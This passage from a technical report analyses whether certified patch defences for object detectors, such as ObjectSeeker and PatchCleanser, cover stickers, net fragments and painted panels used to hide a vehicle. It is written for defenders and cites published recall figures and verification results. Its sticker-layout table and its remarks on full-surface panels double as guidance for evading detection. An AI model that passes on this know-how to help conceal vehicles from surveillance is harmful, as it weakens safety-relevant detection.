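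## Which stickers, net fragments and painted panels a certificate can cover

A defender can usually tell whether a certificate covers a piece of camouflage without running a detector. The check has four steps:

1. List the pixel regions the material could occupy, including every way someone could rearrange it. This list is the region set.
2. Find the smallest region, or the fewest regions, that contain the material in each arrangement.
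3. Mask those regions and see how much of the target stays visible in one piece.
4. Compare the result with what researchers have certified.

Published tests on object detectors cover only one rectangular patch of various sizes, or two square patches, each taking up about 0.5% of the image. The vehicle from the running example, 200 pixels wide and 120 tall in a 640×640 image, illustrates which materials fall within that range.

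### One or two small stickers

A 20×20 sticker covers 0.1% of the image. ObjectSeeker's main tests use a square patch covering 1%, or 64×64 pixels here. By the containment rule, a certificate against that patch covers the sticker anywhere on the vehicle, as well as two stickers that fit inside one 64-pixel square. Stickers further apart need a two-patch certificate. ObjectSeeker's two-patch test used 0.5% squares, or 45×45 pixels at this scale.

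Wherever the 64×64 patch goes, ObjectSeeker's default masks can remove it and still leave a full-height piece of the vehicle visible at one end, at least 58 pixels wide, or 29% of the vehicle. With a 20×20 sticker, that piece is at least 79 pixels wide, or 40%.

Even so, certified recall is low when the patch lies on the object. On PASCAL VOC, Xiang and colleagues reported certified recall of 18.0% with YOLOR and 22.5% with Swin, a transformer-based detector. On MS COCO, it was 15.5% with YOLOR and 11.7% with Swin. Certified recall against two patches was lower still. These averages include many objects smaller than the patch, so a vehicle that fills 6% of the image probably has a better chance of being certified than they suggest.

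The guarantee applies only if the defence is running. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) reports that a small sticker cut a detector's mean average precision from 0.82 to 0.23 in digital tests on Chinese traffic signs, although most of the stickers left the sign's foreground uncovered. A certified defence would cover stickers of that kind.

### Many scattered stickers

With eight stickers, the spread matters more than the number. Eight 20×20 stickers pushed together in two rows of four form an 80×40 block, which is no harder to cover than one sticker of that size. The block fits inside a rectangle that is twice as wide as it is tall and covers 1% of the image's pixels. ObjectSeeker certified 18.8% of PASCAL VOC objects against such a rectangle.

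Spread over the vehicle in two rows, the same stickers leave the defender two options. Masking the 170×80 box around all of them leaves a thin frame at the vehicle's edges, with no piece taller than 20 pixels except the narrow ends. Masking the two rows separately leaves the clear band between them, which is a third of the vehicle. The second option is better, but it depends on where the stickers are, and the attacker can change that cheaply:

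| Layout | Vehicle under stickers | Smallest box around the stickers | Largest clear rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows of four | 13% | 57% | 33% |
| One of the eight moved to the vehicle's centre | 13% | 57% | 18% |
| Original eight, plus one at the centre | 15% | 57% | 17% |
| Original eight, plus four more | 20% | 85% | 11% |

In the second row, the attacker has moved the sticker that was second from the left in the top row. This nearly halves the largest clear rectangle without covering any more of the vehicle. The vehicle would probably look much the same to a person, who can combine what shows through all the gaps, but ObjectSeeker needs the detector to recognise it from one rectangle. In the last row, two of the extra stickers sit in the clear band and the others at the middle of the roof line and the lower edge.

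An attacker can easily move a sticker, so a useful region set has to include every layout the attacker might choose. Nobody seems to have certified a detector against more than two freely movable patches, so no published guarantee for detectors would cover eight movable stickers. Such a guarantee is possible in principle, because it would take 60 stickers of this size to cover the vehicle. It would require a detector that can find a vehicle from very small pieces, or a method that can combine several pieces.

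### Net fragments

A net with strands 2 pixels wide that cross every 20 pixels covers 19% of the surface when draped over the whole vehicle, only a little more than the eight stickers. Its largest clear rectangle is a single 18×18 hole, 1.4% of the vehicle. ObjectSeeker's default lines are 21 pixels apart, so no rectangle between them fits inside a hole. The net also hangs past the vehicle's outline, so the smallest rectangle that contains it is larger than the vehicle, and no certificate is possible for that rectangle.

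A fragment that covers only one end of the vehicle is easier to certify against. If it hangs over the front half and extends 20 pixels past the outline at the front, top and bottom, it fits in a 120×160 rectangle and leaves the rear half clear. The rectangle covers about 5% of the image, which is within the range of patch sizes that Xiang and colleagues tested. A region set that lets the fragment hang anywhere is harder, because the same rectangle placed over the middle leaves only 40 pixels of the vehicle clear at each end.

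A defender who knows the mesh could use masks shaped like the net. PatchCleanser's formula for mask width works for strands as well as squares. With 2-pixel strands and masks shifted in 5-pixel steps, each bar of the mask must be 6 pixels wide. Four horizontal and four vertical shifts then make 16 masks, one of which covers the net wherever it lies. Each mask leaves 49% of the vehicle visible through 14-pixel holes, and a hiding certificate needs only one good masked copy for each position of the net. This assumes a flat, evenly spaced net viewed square on. A fold or a sagging edge can push strands out from under every mask, and allowing for that would take many more masks. Nobody seems to have built such a defence.

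A region set that lets covered pixels take any value describes a net less accurately at longer distances. Once the mesh is finer than a pixel, every pixel on the vehicle mixes net and paint, and no clean pixels remain. *OccRob* (2023), which verifies image classifiers against blocked areas, allows for similar partial coverage by letting the blocking object lie between pixels. If the net makes up 19% of each pixel, it can shift the pixel's value by at most 19% of the full range, or about 48 steps on the 0–255 scale, but the region set does not impose this limit.

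### Panels over the whole surface

Disruptive panels can cover every part of a vehicle that the camera sees. The region set then contains the whole object, and the attacker can fill it with a picture of the empty road behind, which makes the photograph identical to one of the road alone. As with the erased pedestrian, neither a hiding certificate nor an alert certificate is possible unless the detector gets ordinary empty roads wrong, and more computation or a better detector would not change this.

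The argument assumes that nothing outside the panels reveals the vehicle. A shadow on the road, or an uncovered wheel or window, would make the two photographs different, and a detector could in principle learn to use that difference. To use a wheel, the defender would need a detector that reports a vehicle from a wheel alone, and it might wrongly report vehicles in photographs of spare tyres.

### Limits on what paint and cloth can do

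These certificates assume the attacker can set each pixel to any value. Real paint can't show the road behind the vehicle from every angle, and the same light falls on all the panels. Xiang and colleagues call their own certificates "over-conservative" against physical attacks for this reason, and leave using physical limits to future work.

Scattered and whole-surface camouflage could be much easier to certify if each pixel can change only by a limited amount. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It divides a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit into 196 blocks of 2×2 pixels. The attacker may change at most k blocks, each by at most ε in L2 norm.

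Checking every choice of blocks would be slow, so their verifier uses a looser rule, under which the sizes of the changes in all the blocks may add up to at most kε. This rule allows every attack that the original rule allows, so a proof against it also holds under the original. In a test on 5×5 images, the worst case under the looser rule differed by 0.34% on average from the one found by a much slower method that accounts for the choice of blocks.

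Nakagawa and colleagues ran the verifier on 100 digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The table shows how often they proved that one chosen wrong label could not win:

| Blocks the attacker may change | Ordinary training, ε = 0.02 | Training against attacks, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 91% |
| Ten | 83% | 80% |
| All 196 | 83% | 70% |

In the last row, the attacker can alter the entire image, much as panels could cover a whole vehicle, and most of the proofs still succeed. No certificate would be possible in this case if the attacker could change pixel values without limit.

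The changes are faint, though. An ε of 0.10 allows each pixel in a block to change by about 13 steps out of 255 if all four change equally, and turning a whole block from black to white would need an ε 20 times as large. A complete certificate would also have to rule out the other eight wrong labels. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks and acknowledge that fixed blocks may fit real patches badly. A 2×2 sticker that crosses block boundaries both horizontally and vertically touches four blocks, so a limit of ten blocks allows only two such stickers.

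For detectors, the closest equivalent is the YOLO task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which also appeared in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Every pixel may change within a bound, so a proof would cover a slight repainting of the whole object, in any number of pieces. But the network is far smaller than a working detector, and *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar-image detectors, calls formal verification of detectors the size of YOLOX infeasible in most cases.

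The permitted changes are also far smaller than real camouflage needs. In the 2026 contest, a task on small vision transformers allows each colour value to change by one step out of 255. The fine net described above could change a pixel by 48 steps, and a coat of paint could easily change it by more.

Another approach limits the attacker to plain colours. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks whose units output only −1 or +1. If a rectangle at a known position has a single grey level, c, the input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of c, so the unit's output can flip at most once as c increases. A network with 1,000 first-layer units therefore has at most 1,000 flips, and its answer is constant between them, so the verifier needs to test at most 1,001 grey levels for each position. Goyal and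 Dutta prove that the problem is NP-complete if every pixel in the rectangle can take its own value, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

The argument does not depend on the patch being a rectangle, so it applies equally to a net or a set of stickers in a known layout, provided that every piece is the same grey. If eight stickers can each be a different grey, the number of combinations to test can exceed 10^19. The result is also theoretical and does not cover ordinary networks or detectors.

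If the paints and layout are known exactly, a defender could test every combination. Eight stickers in five possible colours give 390,625 images, which a detector would process in about six minutes at the speed Xiang and colleagues reached with eight graphics cards. The result would be a proof, but only for that layout in that light, because clouds, dust or a slightly different camera angle would produce images outside the list. Nobody seems to have certified a full-size detector against a realistic range of paint, cloth and lighting.

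### Alarms and known positions

For classifiers, alert certificates need half as many masks applied to each image at once as recovery certificates do. With PatchCleanser's mask set, an alert certificate for eight patches would still require about 145 million masked images, so certifying against scattered stickers remains impractical.

For detectors, the saving mostly disappears, because alert and recovery guarantees are interchangeable when the output only has to overlap the object. An alert defence that guarantees a tight box whenever it raises no alert might be easier to build than a recovery defence that always returns one. Xiang and colleagues listed no defences of that kind when they classified certified detectors, and no later work seems to have produced one.

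Knowing that the material can lie only on the vehicle helps even less. It removes most arrangements from the region set, but mostly the easy ones, since patches over the object are the hardest to certify against.

Knowing which parts of a vehicle must stay clear is much more useful than knowing how many pieces cover it or what shape they are. A driver may need the front quarter uncovered, for example. If the detector finds the vehicle in a crop that shows only that quarter, this one masked image is enough to certify it against any stickers, netting or paint on the rest, whatever their number or shape. If the quarter spans 50 pixels, ObjectSeeker's default masks could keep at least 30 of them visible.

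Nakagawa and colleagues note that their method can also exclude impossible places, since "stickers cannot be placed on the sky", but they don't measure the benefit. Nobody seems to have tested a detector certificate that assumes certain parts of an object must stay clear. Such a certificate would also hold only if attackers left those parts uncovered, and someone hiding a parked vehicle could cover its windows because they don't need to see out.

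### Uncertified does not mean vulnerable

An object can lack a certificate because a successful attack exists, because the only successful attacks use pixel values that no material can produce, or because the defence's proof method is too weak. The defender can't tell from a failed certification which of these is true. Even the impossibility result for whole-surface panels shows only that some pattern, an exact picture of the road behind the vehicle, would hide it. A particular paint scheme may not, just as Niederhut's bold checkerboard shirt never hid its wearer.

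Zheng and colleagues give the clearest example of good performance without a guarantee. In their test with three patches, the heuristic defences PAD and NutNet kept YOLOv3's average precision above 80, although neither has a certificate against even one patch. A better attack could lower those scores, with no guaranteed limit on the drop.

Certified figures can also be close to what attackers achieve, especially when the patch is small. In 2025 work on alert certificates for classifiers, Zhou and colleagues attacked the defences with real optimised patches, which they believe nobody had done before. The certified figures came closer to the defences' measured success as the patch shrank from 96 to 32 pixels.

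Physical conditions widen the gap between the attacks a certificate allows for and how patches behave in front of a camera. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. As the camera moved back to nine metres, average precision rose from 60% to 85% because the patches became less effective. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on the photographs because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.
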